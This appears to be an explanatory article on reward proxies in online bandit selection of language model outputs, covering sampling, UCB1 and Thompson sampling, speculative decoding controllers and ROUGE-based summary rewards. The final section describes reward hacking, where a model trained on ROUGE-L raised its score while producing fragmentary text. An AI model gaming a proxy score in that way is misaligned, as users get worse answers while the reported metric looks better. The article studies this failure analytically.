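# Reward proxies and user value in the online selection of language model outputs

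## How choosing outputs online becomes a bandit problem

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant is such a program inside a larger service. Before an answer reaches the user, other software in the service may adjust how freely the model writes, pick one of several drafts, or send the question to a different model. Some of this software learns while it serves users. It makes a choice, records a number that reflects the result, such as whether the user clicked or how long the answer took, and gradually favours the choices that scored well. Researchers call this online learning, in contrast to learning once from a fixed set of data. The recorded number is a reward proxy, a computable score that stands in for the value the service is meant to deliver.

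### How a model samples text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers can change the draw without touching the model, most simply through the temperature. If u(i) is the raw score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

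exp(u(i)/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u(j)/τ) over all tokens j.

If three tokens have scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. At temperature 0.5, the top-scoring token rises to 87 percent and the last falls below 2 percent. At temperature 2, the probabilities are 51, 31 and 19 percent, and the text becomes more varied and more erratic.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the other common control, top-p or nucleus sampling. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest top-ranked set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. An example in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) shows how much the cut-off can matter. With p at 0.75, a Chinese word for "fox" had a more than 16 percent chance of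 being sampled from a set of otherwise English candidates. Lowering p to 0.7 excluded it, leaving "fox" at 50 percent, "dog" at 29 percent and "cube" at 21 percent.

Randomness is useful in generating text because the most probable text can be poor. Holtzman and colleagues showed this with GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they searched for high-probability continuations of a story about unicorns, the output repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Sampling from the full distribution drifted into nonsense instead, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together have a real chance of producing a bad draw. The repetition is a small example of a proxy diverging from value. The model's own probability is easy to compute, and ordinary good prose scores well on it, but the text that scores highest is useless.

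### What a system can choose while serving

No single setting suits every prompt, because sometimes hundreds of next words are reasonable and sometimes only one is. A decoding controller sets how a model generates text, for example its temperature, without changing the model's weights. The one in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) receives a numerical representation of the prompt and the number of parallel attempts the system can make. It then picks one configuration for the whole answer, and the reward arrives only when the answer is complete. A riskier setting may work better when the system can make many attempts, since one success can be enough, but a more conservative setting is safer when it can make only a few.

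A system can also leave generation unchanged and choose an output afterwards. An output selector may have several candidate answers and show the user one of them, often the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second model that gives answers numerical scores, and developers usually train it on human preferences. The selector may instead choose which model replies. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study that choice in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, treating each model as an "expert" and using the features of the prompt to decide which expert should answer.

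All three choices are multi-armed bandit problems, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. An arm is an option the algorithm can choose, such as a temperature of 0.3, the second draft, or the cheaper model. The algorithm picks one arm per round and receives a reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and counts clicks. Whatever the site knows about the visitor beforehand, such as location, is the context. For a language model, the context is usually a numerical representation of the prompt and sometimes of the user.

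The difficulty comes from bandit feedback, which means the algorithm observes only the result of the option it chose. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how the others did that day, but a chat service that shows the second draft gets no information about how the user would have reacted to the first. The service therefore has to explore by sometimes showing an answer that looks worse, to learn whether it is. Wei and colleagues quantify this difficulty in a setting where the system can also get feedback on only a small share of prompts. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their guarantee is worse by the square root of the number of models when the system observes only the chosen model's reward instead of every model's, which is a factor of three with nine models.

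The usual yardstick is regret, the total reward lost by not having chosen the best option every time. If μ(a) is the average reward of arm a, and μ* the average reward of the best arm, then after T rounds

regret = T × μ* − (the sum of μ(a) over the arms actually chosen).

With contexts, regret is measured against the best rule for matching arms to contexts instead of the single best arm. An algorithm whose regret grows much more slowly than T has in effect learned what to do, because its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

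### Two algorithms on two arms

A learner that always repeats whatever has scored best so far can get stuck on a worse option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of three arms that succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time. Suppose the learner starts with the 70 percent arm and succeeds twice. Its estimate for that arm is now above the 50 percent it assumes for the other two, so it keeps choosing that arm. Further trials bring the estimate close to 70 percent, still above 50 percent, so the learner may never try the others.

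UCB1, an algorithm from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, avoids the trap by adding a bonus for ignorance. It tries each arm once. From then on it picks the arm with the highest index, where

index = average reward so far + √(2 ln n / k),

n is the number of rounds played and k the number of times the algorithm has chosen that arm. The bonus shrinks as an arm accumulates trials and creeps up again while the arm sits idle.

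Let the two arms be a low and a high temperature, and let the reward be 1 if the user copies the answer and 0 otherwise. With an invented run of rewards, the first seven rounds look like this:

| Round | Index, low temperature | Index, high temperature | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | low | 1 |
| 2 | – | – | high | 0 |
| 3 | 2.18 | 1.18 | low | 0 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.48 | low | 1 |
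| 5 | 1.63 | 1.67 | high | 1 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.77 | high | 0 |
| 7 | 1.76 | 1.43 | low | |

In round 5, the algorithm chooses the high temperature, even though it has earned nothing so far and the low one has averaged two thirds. One trial is little evidence, so the high temperature's bonus is large enough to outweigh the difference.

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds. For two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.2, their bound is about 370 after 10,000 rounds, while choosing between the arms by coin toss each round would give an expected regret of 1,000.

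Thompson sampling reaches a similar balance through random sampling. For each arm, it keeps a distribution of plausible success rates instead of a single estimate. When rewards are 0 or 1, this can be a beta distribution, which has two parameters. Both start at 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. Each success adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. In each round, the algorithm draws one success rate from each arm's distribution and chooses the arm with the higher draw.

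On the same two arms, suppose the first draws are 0.62 for the low temperature and 0.35 for the high. The low temperature is chosen, the user copies the answer, and its parameters become (2, 1). In round 2 the draws are 0.48 and 0.71, so the high temperature is chosen, but it fails and its parameters become (1, 2). It now has a one in six chance of being chosen in the next round. Suppose the low temperature is chosen instead and the user ignores its answer. Its parameters become (2, 2), and the high temperature's chance rises to 30 percent. If the high temperature is then chosen in round 4 and fails again, its chance falls to 20 percent. As Russo and colleagues point out, an arm's chance of being chosen is also the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the best arm. Exploration therefore decreases as it becomes clearer which arm is best.

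Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and was meant for clinical trials. In a trial, the reward is the patient's health, which is close to what everyone involved wants. Slivkins lists the rewards in modern applications: clicks for web design, revenue for advertising, and whether the user follows the recommendation for recommender systems. The algorithms run the same way on all of these, and their guarantees apply to whatever number the designers supply as the reward.

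### Four quantities behind one reward

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a script that removes duplicate rows from a customer spreadsheet. The user copies the script, and the system logs a 1 as the reward proxy.

User-perceived utility is how useful the user judges the answer to be. Copying is an unreliable sign of it, because the user may have copied the script only to show a colleague what was wrong with it, or may have learned everything necessary by reading it and copied nothing. Measured benefit is what an independent check would find, for instance whether the script removes all the duplicates and no other rows. A user may be pleased with a script that silently deletes two customers who share a name. Long-term value is the benefit or harm to the user that appears only after the interaction, over days or months. For example, someone may notice the missing customers at the end of the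 quarter, or the user may have learned enough to write the next script alone.

None of the four can be reliably inferred from the others, and a service usually has plenty of data only on the first. Bouneffouf and Feraud (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models*, survey the rewards used when bandits tune language models. They list BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference text, along with external fact checkers, human ratings and implicit signs of engagement. Only human ratings involve asking someone for a judgment. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) describes a subtler signal, in which the system treats a resubmitted query as a sign of dissatisfaction. This is a sensible guess and requires no extra effort from the user, but people also ask again because they liked the first answer and want another, and many dissatisfied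 people leave without asking again.

The basic bandit model treats each round as independent, with a new user and an immediate reward. Long-term value is hard to fit into this model because it appears only after thousands of further rounds, and earlier answers may have changed the user by then.

Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) reviewed over a hundred papers in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* and concluded that bandit-controlled decoding works best when the aim is speed or the acceptance of draft tokens. They found that its rewards are often designed by hand and capture perceived quality, safety and long-term utility poorly. For this they cite two papers, both on speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, so the evidence on decoding alone is narrow. They make much the same complaint about systems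 that choose which documents to retrieve or which model answers, where manually specified rewards may prove brittle once tasks or user preferences shift. They did not test rewards against users' judgments, but their conclusion is plausible because speed can be measured directly, so that the proxy and the value nearly coincide, while there is no comparable way to measure whether an answer helped.

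### What a wrong reward does

A little algebra shows how much true value an operator can lose by relying on an imperfect proxy. Let v(a) be the average true value of arm a, where "true value" is whichever of the other three quantities the operator cares about, and let r(a) be the arm's average proxy reward on the same scale. Assume v(a) and r(a) differ by at most e for every arm. Let a* be the arm with the highest average true value and b the arm with the highest average proxy reward.

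When the learner picks arm a, the true loss in that round is v(a*) − v(a). Since v(a*) is at most r(a*) + e, and v(a) is at least r(a) − e,

v(a*) − v(a) ≤ r(a*) − r(a) + 2e ≤ r(b) − r(a) + 2e.

The last step holds because no arm has a higher proxy average than b. Adding up T rounds gives

true regret ≤ proxy regret + 2eT.

Of the two terms on the right, a better algorithm can reduce only the proxy regret. With an error of 0.05, 100,000 rounds, and two arms that differ by 0.2 on the proxy, UCB1 keeps its expected proxy regret below about 460, but the error term adds another 10,000 to the bound. The same inequality holds with contexts, provided the error stays within e for every arm in every context. That condition is hard to meet when the proxy is clicks.

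How close a system comes to this upper bound depends on how the proxy orders the arms. If the best arm's true lead over every other arm exceeds 2e, the proxy still ranks it first, and the learner finds it. Banerjee and Gopalan (2023), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study a related problem in which the learner sees true rewards but fits them with a model too simple to represent them. Earlier work had shown that in the worst case such a learner's regret grows in proportion to time. They give cases where it does not, including one with two arms worth 20 and 18. Their model can only express rewards in the ratio three to one, so even its closest fit is off by 8.5, more than four times the gap between the arms. Yet every estimate it can produce ranks the first arm higher, so a learner that follows the estimates incurs no regret.

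When the proxy reverses the order of the arms, more data makes the learner more likely to favor the worse one, even if every observation is accurate. Suppose a careful answer has a true value of 0.6 and a glib one 0.5, but users copy the careful answer 50 percent of the time and the glib one 60 percent. The glib answer has the higher copy rate about 59 percent of the time after ten trials of each, and about 91 percent of the time after a hundred. After a thousand trials of each, the chance that the careful answer has the higher copy rate is a few in a million.

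A good bandit algorithm makes this worse. Auer and colleagues' result implies that UCB1 would choose the careful answer fewer than 9,300 times on average in 100,000 rounds, because that answer scores lower on the proxy. Users would get the glib answer in the remaining 90,000 or so rounds, losing 0.1 in true value each time, or more than 9,000 in total. Choosing at random would lose about 5,000. Over a million rounds, the careful answer's share falls to about 1 percent, while the copy rate on the operator's dashboard rises towards its maximum.

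A small error can also do serious harm, because e is an absolute amount and the real reward may be rare. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent moves between states, including a goal worth a large reward M and a step on the way to it. The proxy assigns the step a reward of only M/20. But after reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again, so under the proxy, pursuing the goal earns less on average than staying on the step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there permanently. A simple bandit has no states to get stuck in, but a chat product with returning users does, and many of its signals, such as opening an answer or coming back the next day, are steps towards being helped.

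Some of the later cases have no fixed set of arms. Their developers use the live signals to update the model's weights through further training. These systems belong with the bandits because the same signals determine what users see. The inequality also covers them if we count every version of the model that training could produce as an arm, but assuming that e is small for all those versions is a far stronger assumption than assuming it is small for two temperatures.

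## Speculative decoding controllers that reward accepted tokens

A large language model makes a full pass through its network for each token, and the passes must run one after another because each token depends on the ones before it. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check all the guesses in one pass. A decoding controller can choose which small model to use and how many tokens it guesses. Most such controllers learn from the number of guesses the large model accepts, which is a reward proxy for speed.

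### Drafting and exact verification

The method comes from Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and from Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. One round goes as follows:

1. The small model, called the drafter, writes K tokens one at a time.
2. The large model computes its own probabilities at all K positions in a single pass, which takes about as long as generating one token.
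3. From left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the large model's probability for the token and q(x) the drafter's.
4. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement, with probabilities proportional to max(0, p − q). If all K tokens pass, it draws one bonus token from the large model.

Every round therefore yields at least one token, even if the drafter is useless.

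Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The large model gives them probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the drafter gives them 70, 20 and 10. The drafter proposes the first token too often, so the software accepts it only five times in seven, which reduces its share to 50 percent. The software always accepts the other two, which contribute 20 and 10 percent. In the remaining 20 percent of cases, it rejects the draft and draws a replacement. The replacement is always the second or third token, with equal chance, because the large model gives each of them 10 points more than the drafter does. Each therefore gains 10 percent, and the totals are 50, 30 and 20, the same as the large model's probabilities.

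The same calculation works for any pair of models. Accepted drafts contribute the smaller of p and q to each token's probability, and replacements contribute the rest of p. Leviathan and colleagues measured a two- to threefold speedup on Google's T5-XXL with identical outputs. In the second paper, a DeepMind team measured a speedup of 2 to 2.5 times on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and noted that the method preserves the distribution up to hardware rounding.

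### What a bad reward can cost

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *BANDITSPEC* that this guarantee still holds when the controller learns as it runs. As long as it chooses each round's settings from the history so far, the finished text has the same distribution as text from the large model alone. All arms then have the same average answer quality, so even a controller with a badly chosen reward would give users equally good answers, but more slowly.

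BanditSpec's reward ignores answer quality, but under exact verification a quality signal would have the same average for every arm, so adding it would only add noise. This weakens the criticism of hand-designed decoding rewards that Chen and colleagues base partly on BanditSpec.

The complaint applies when verification is approximate. *Efficient Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Accelerating Speculative Decoding in Large Language Models* (2025) loosens the acceptance test by a tolerance that depends on the large model's uncertainty, on the grounds that the strict test rejects too many plausible tokens when several would do. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.1 would raise the first token's share from 50 to 57 percent, making the output more like the drafter's. If a controller could set the tolerance and were rewarded for accepted tokens, the most lenient setting would always score best,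 and at the extreme the user would get the small model's text. More recent work on such "lossy" methods includes *Margins, Not Windows* (2026).

The complaint also applies to controllers that could change the temperature or replace the large model with a smaller one. Those changes would alter the answers, and a count of accepted tokens would not show whether the answers had become worse.

### BanditSpec: choosing a drafter

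In Hou and colleagues' first experiment, the arms are four drafting methods. Three look up likely continuations in existing text, which works well when the answer repeats much of the prompt, as in code editing. The fourth, Eagle-2, uses a small trained network. The reward is the number of tokens gained in the round, including the one the large model always supplies. Regret is the number of extra rounds the controller needs to finish an answer compared with the best single arm.

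Fewer rounds mean a faster answer only if rounds take about equally long, and the results show that they don't. On Spec Bench, a mixed set of prompts, Eagle-2 gained 3.94 tokens per round with LLaMA3-8B and produced 98 tokens per second. EXP3Spec, one of the two bandit controllers, gained only 3.65 tokens per round but produced 102 per second. A likely reason is that looking text up takes less time than running a network. The other controller, a variant of UCB1 called UCBSpec, did better on both measures, with 3.98 tokens per round and 106 per second.

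In the second experiment, the reward was instead throughput, the number of tokens generated per second. The arms were draft lengths from zero to four tokens, and the server handled batches of up to 50 prompts. A busy processor has little spare capacity for checking guesses that may turn out wrong. With the model Qwen2, always drafting four tokens was slower than not drafting at all on roughly 80 of 500 samples. UCBSpec came close to the best length for each sample.

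### TapOut: choosing when to stop

A fixed draft length wastes computation on hard passages and stops too early on easy ones. *TapOut* (Sridhar, Sinnadurai and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a bandit to choose among five rules for ending a draft. One rule stops when the drafter's probability for its top token falls below 0.8. Another stops when the gap between the probabilities of its top two tokens falls below 0.2. The other three use the entropy of the drafter's distribution, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

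In the version that worked best, UCB1 picks one rule at the start of each round. The drafter writes until the rule stops it or it reaches 128 tokens, a cap chosen to be practically unlimited. The large model then checks the draft, and the software updates the average reward of the rule it used. Sridhar and colleagues compared two rewards:

first reward = accepted tokens / maximum draft length

blended reward = ½ × (accepted tokens / maximum draft length) + ½ × (accepted tokens / drafted tokens)

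They ran both on SpecBench with a one-billion-parameter Llama drafting for an eight-billion-parameter one. In these results for four of the thirteen categories, a speed of 1 is that of ordinary speculative decoding with six-token drafts:

| Category | Drafted tokens accepted, first reward | Speed, first reward | Drafted tokens accepted, blended reward | Speed, blended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
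| Coding | 48% | 0.78 | 83% | 1.18 |
| Math | 53% | 0.82 | 86% | 1.13 |
| Translation | 42% | 0.99 | 73% | 1.34 |
| Roleplay | 77% | 1.28 | 77% | 1.28 |

With the first reward, the controller was slower than the fixed six-token draft in seven of the thirteen categories. This reward divides the number of accepted tokens by the maximum draft length, which never changes, so it effectively just counts accepted tokens. It has no penalty for rejected tokens. Making a draft longer can add accepted tokens but never remove any, so the rule that produces the longest drafts tends to earn the highest reward, even when the large model rejects much of what is drafted. The paper calls this reward an incomplete proxy for throughput. On roleplay, both rewards gave the same speed and acceptance rate, so they probably led the controller to much the same rules.

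Suppose a pass of the large model takes one unit of time and drafting each token takes 0.1. Arm A drafts 20 tokens, of which the large model accepts 8. Arm B drafts 6, of which it accepts 5. Arm C drafts one, which it always accepts. The large model also generates one token itself in each pass.

| Arm | First reward | Blended reward | Time per round | Tokens per round | Tokens per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
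| A | 0.063 | 0.231 | 3.0 | 9 | 3.00 |
| B | 0.039 | 0.436 | 1.6 | 6 | 3.75 |
| C | 0.008 | 0.504 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.82 |

The first reward ranks arm A highest, although B is 25 percent faster. Arm A spends two units of time drafting twenty tokens and discards twelve of them. The blended reward puts B ahead of A, but it ranks the conservative arm C above both, although C runs at less than half of B's speed. With a maximum of 128, the blended reward depends almost entirely on the acceptance rate because the length term is so small. If the maximum were 20, the same formula would score the arms 0.400, 0.542 and 0.525 and put B first. The maximum therefore affects which arm the controller learns to prefer, although it was not meant to matter.

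In one of TapOut's own results, the acceptance rate is a misleading guide to speed. When a one-billion-parameter model drafted for a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the benchmark MT-Bench, one entropy rule had 88 percent of its tokens accepted but ran at 0.93 times the baseline speed. The rule based on the top token's probability had 82 percent accepted and ran at 1.16 times the baseline. The controller, using the blended reward, came close to that speed, at 1.15. Its advantage over a good fixed rule is generally small. On SpecBench with the smaller pair of models, it reached 1.22, against 1.21 for the best single rule. The controller mainly saves tuning, since it needed no threshold search, while the competing rules' thresholds had been tuned on SpecBench.

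A second version of TapOut chooses again at every token and receives a reward of 1 if the large model accepts the token and 0 otherwise. It was usually slower, which the TapOut paper attributes to this reward carrying no information about throughput.

### Why wall time is not always the reward

Tokens per unit of time would have ranked all three arms correctly, and a server can measure it with a clock. But a controller that restarts with each question has few rounds to learn from. A 300-token answer takes only 60 rounds at five tokens per round, so if the reward is noisy, the controller may not identify the best arm before the answer is finished.

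Kim, Jung and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Drafter Speculative Decoding with Alignment Feedback*, found that even the number of accepted tokens is noisy. They used five drafters, each specialised in translating from one language. On Japanese text, the large model accepted no tokens from the Japanese specialist in half of all rounds, and none from the others in 68 to 74 percent. Kim and colleagues instead reward the overlap between the drafter's and the large model's probability distributions, averaged over the draft. At a single position, the overlap is the chance that the large model accepts the drafted token, which was 80 percent in the three-token example. This reward gives a graded score even to a draft whose first token is rejected.

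Kim and colleagues measure how easily a bandit can tell two drafters apart by squaring the difference between their average rewards and dividing by the larger variance. In their figures for the Japanese specialist and its closest rival, the overlap reward scores about 3.5 times higher on this measure than the accepted-token count. With small independent drafters, rewarding overlap instead of the count raised the speedup over plain decoding from 2.05 to 2.23 on coding and from 1.99 to 2.24 on math. With Eagle drafters the differences were small, and the count did slightly better on translation and question answering. Overlap is a less direct proxy for elapsed time than the count, but it often generated text faster because the controller learned sooner. This works when the drafters take about equally long to run, as the independent drafters should because they share one architecture.

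Probabilities have another advantage over measured time: software can compute them for drafters it did not use. *Not-a-Bandit* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a method called HedgeSpec. Once the large model has verified a stretch of text, the software runs that text through every other drafter and calculates how likely each was to have its next token accepted at each position. From these probabilities it estimates how many tokens each drafter would have gained. The estimate is correct on average because the verified text follows the large model's distribution whichever drafter was used. The controller sometimes has to wait a few more rounds for enough verified text, because another drafter might have got further than the one that ran.

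This removes the bandit feedback problem, and with it the need to explore, though it can't be done when the reward is a user's reaction. It also adds little time, because a drafter's pass took 2.5 milliseconds and the large model's took 76. With seven specialist drafters for an eight-billion-parameter Llama, HedgeSpec averaged 90 tokens per second. BanditSpec's two algorithms averaged 69 and 65, less than the 74 of a single general-purpose drafter. They did beat the general drafter with Qwen-3-8B, whose longer answers gave them more rounds to learn in.

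When some arms take longer than others, the reward has to account for time. *SP²EC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images and video. These models draft for themselves by skipping some of their layers or ignoring part of the visual input. Keeping more layers improves the drafts but slows drafting. On Qwen2.5-VL, a method called KnapSpec, which selects the layers to keep, gained 4.12 tokens per round and ran 1.29 times as fast as plain decoding. Adding UCBSpec raised the gain to 4.38 tokens but lowered the speedup to 1.24 times.

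Huang and colleagues divide the accepted count by the time a round takes with each configuration. They measure that time in advance, so the controller only has to learn the count. Their algorithm gained 4.14 tokens per round and reached 1.35. It also explores less than UCBSpec, so the reward doesn't account for all of the improvement. They assume that speed rises to a single peak as the model keeps more layers, so the algorithm tries only the neighbours of the current best configuration. UCBSpec used configurations outside the best three in about half its rounds, compared with 6 to 16 percent for the new algorithm.

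Measuring times in advance suits a machine that handles one request at a time, as in these experiments. On a shared server, the time per round also depends on other users' requests. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) describes how changes in request traffic can make speculation slower than plain decoding, and *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026) adds that the relative time drafting takes varies with software and hardware. A controller rewarded for measured speed may therefore drop a good draft length because it tried that length when the server was busy.

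*FASER* (2026) handles this by estimating acceptance and latency separately for the current batch size and share of the processor. It then picks the draft length with the lowest estimated time per token. *SpecBlock* (2026) uses a bandit to decide when to retrain the drafter during service, and does reward it with measured changes in throughput. But it discards measurements in which noise would be magnified, and it monitors accepted length as a safeguard. If accepted length falls for three consecutive intervals, the system restores an earlier drafter and resets the bandit's estimates.

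Even an exact measure of time doesn't settle whose time should count. A server can generate more total tokens per second by processing more requests together, but each user then waits longer for an answer. Kim and colleagues prioritize the speed of individual responses and argue that this usually gives users a better experience than keeping the processor fully used. They measured speedups and acceptance rates but did not ask users about their experience.

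## Decoding controllers that reward text overlap or correct answers

A controller that sets the temperature or top-p changes the answer itself, so a badly chosen reward can make the answer worse as well as delay it. Researchers have trained such controllers to maximize either similarity to a human-written text or the correctness of the final answer. More theoretical work assumes that the system learns, after each answer, how useful the user found it.

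### A composite reward for summaries

In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that resets the temperature and top-p before every token while a language model writes a summary. The network receives the model's internal representation of the text, its 50 highest raw token scores, the length of the text so far and the entropy of the next-token distribution. It outputs a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1.0. Each choice of settings affects the text on which later choices are based, so training the network is a reinforcement learning problem rather than a simple bandit problem.

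Once the summary is complete, the software adds up five terms and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1:

- ROUGE-L, the similarity to a human-written reference summary, with a weight of 0.5
- a penalty for departing from an ideal length calculated from the source, with a weight of 0.2
- a capped bonus for using words of more than four letters from the source, with a weight of 0.1
- a penalty if more than 30 percent of the words are repeats
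- a penalty of 0.05 if the summary lacks sentence-ending punctuation

ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, with gaps allowed (*Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, 2020). This reward uses the F1 version, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the summary, and R is its length divided by the number of words in the reference.

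Bhardwaj and colleagues used two small models, Granite with two billion parameters and Qwen with half a billion, and trained each controller on 100 prompts. They compared the controllers with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and with a fixed temperature of 0.3. The last column shows the change in average reward between the first and last checks during training.

| Texts and model | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 | Learned | Change during training |
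|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow guides, Granite | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +22.9% |
| Scientific papers, Granite | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | −4.4% |
| BookSum chapters, Granite | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +22.1% |
| WikiHow guides, Qwen | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | −43.6% |
| Scientific papers, Qwen | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +54.1% |
| BookSum chapters, Qwen | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +57.1% |

The learned controller beat both baselines in all six cases, but every score in the table is the same reward it learned to raise. The paper reports no human ratings and no independent measure such as a fact check, so the results show that the controller can raise this formula's score, but not whether anyone would prefer the summaries.

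The percentages are also hard to interpret, because the zero point of the scale depends on the constants chosen for the rescaling. The paper's abstract highlights a gain of 88 percent over greedy decoding on BookSum with Granite, from 0.147 to 0.277. With constants that made every score 0.1 higher, the same improvement would have been 53 percent.

The abstract's other headline figure, a 79 percent gain on WikiHow with Qwen, comes from the run in which the reward fell by 43.6 percent during training, so the controller may have done better when barely trained than when finished. Before training, a network of this kind typically outputs values near the middle of its range, here a temperature of about 0.7 and a top-p of about 0.9. Neither baseline used those settings. Some of the gain may come from a higher temperature, which could be set without training.

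Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained controllers on variants of the reward, using Granite and the scientific papers. With ROUGE-L alone, the controller scored 0.169, against 0.158 for greedy decoding and 0.170 for the fixed temperature. This experiment can't establish their conclusion that overlap alone is insufficient to capture the quality of a summary, though that may be true, because it measures only how far the controller could raise each reward. A reward unrelated to quality, such as one for ending with a full stop, might have produced the largest gain. The result does suggest that the controller had trouble improving overlap, so much of the composite reward's gain probably came from the other terms. The coverage bonus seems to have mattered little, since the learned score was 0.349 without it and 0.353 with it.

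This reward is also hard to learn from in a live service. ROUGE-L needs a reference summary, and someone who already had a good summary would have little reason to ask for one. The controller can learn beforehand from collected examples, but it cannot learn from new requests unless the service drops ROUGE-L, the largest term in the reward.

### How a false summary can win

Suppose the reference summary of a medical article reads, "The drug reduced the risk of stroke in patients over sixty." A model produces two candidates:

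- False: "The drug increased the risk of stroke in patients over sixty."
- Faithful: "Patients over sixty had fewer strokes when they took the drug."

All three sentences have eleven words. The false summary shares ten of them with the reference in the same order, so its ROUGE-L score is 10/11. The faithful one shares at most three in order, "patients over sixty", so it scores 3/11. Both candidates end with a full stop and stay well below the repetition limit, so the length, punctuation and repetition terms can't separate them. The coverage bonus depends on the article. The table assumes the case most favourable to the faithful summary, in which it earns the full bonus and the false one earns nothing.

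| | False summary | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.909 | 0.273 |
| ROUGE-L × 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.136 |
| Coverage bonus | 0 | 0.100 |
| Total before the shared terms | 0.455 | 0.236 |

The false summary still scores much higher, and rescaling the totals doesn't change their order. *GO FIGURE* (2020), a study of metrics for factual accuracy, gives a similar example from a news summary about Scotland's renewable energy output. Replacing "increased" with "decreased" reverses the meaning but leaves 20 of the sentence's 21 words unchanged.

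However, a controller chooses settings rather than choosing between these two sentences, so mistakes on single summaries might cancel out over thousands of documents. ROUGE's rankings of whole summarisation systems have matched human rankings fairly well, which gives this idea some support. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) acknowledges this but finds that ROUGE scores barely distinguish good summaries of the same article from bad ones. The finding is based on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles.

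Even ROUGE's agreement with human judgment about whole systems may not help a controller. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) found that their best estimate of this correlation fell close to zero when they compared only pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts researchers usually report. Two temperature settings of one model are likely to be such a pair. In the ROUGE-only experiment, the three ways of decoding differed by at most 0.012.

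Text overlap is a particularly weak measure of factual accuracy. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (2020) compared ROUGE-L with human ratings of factual accuracy for machine-written summaries of medical trials. Higher scores went with better ratings, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

ROUGE is better at catching very bad text. *AgreeSum* (2021) notes that very low scores can flag summaries that are off topic, extremely short or repetitive. Small models like those Bhardwaj and colleagues used can easily produce such text, especially with greedy decoding, so their controller may well have improved some summaries. Human ratings of a few hundred summaries would have helped determine whether it did.

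### What happened when models trained on ROUGE

Researchers had used ROUGE-L as a reward long before, to train the summarising model itself. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), one version of a model learned only to imitate reference summaries. A second version started from the first and then learned only to raise ROUGE-L, while a third combined both objectives. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10, without knowing which version had written them.

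| Training objective | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version with the highest ROUGE-L score was the least readable and least relevant. One of its summaries, of an article about a Formula 1 race, began with a sentence copied from the article and ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored higher on overlap than the summaries from the other two versions. This is reward hacking, because the score rose while the text got worse. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) describes the same pattern, in which summaries start reasonably and then drift into meaningless text.

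A decoding controller can do less of this damage because it can make the model's choices more or less random but can't train new behaviour into the model. The penalties for repetition and missing punctuation would also apply to some of these fragments, though neither penalises a false statement.

The 2017 experiment also addressed this problem by combining imitation with ROUGE-L. Imitation kept the text readable while ROUGE-L brought it closer to the reference, and people preferred the resulting summaries to those produced with either objective alone. Another option is to replace ROUGE with a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that people judged summaries optimised for such a model to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE.

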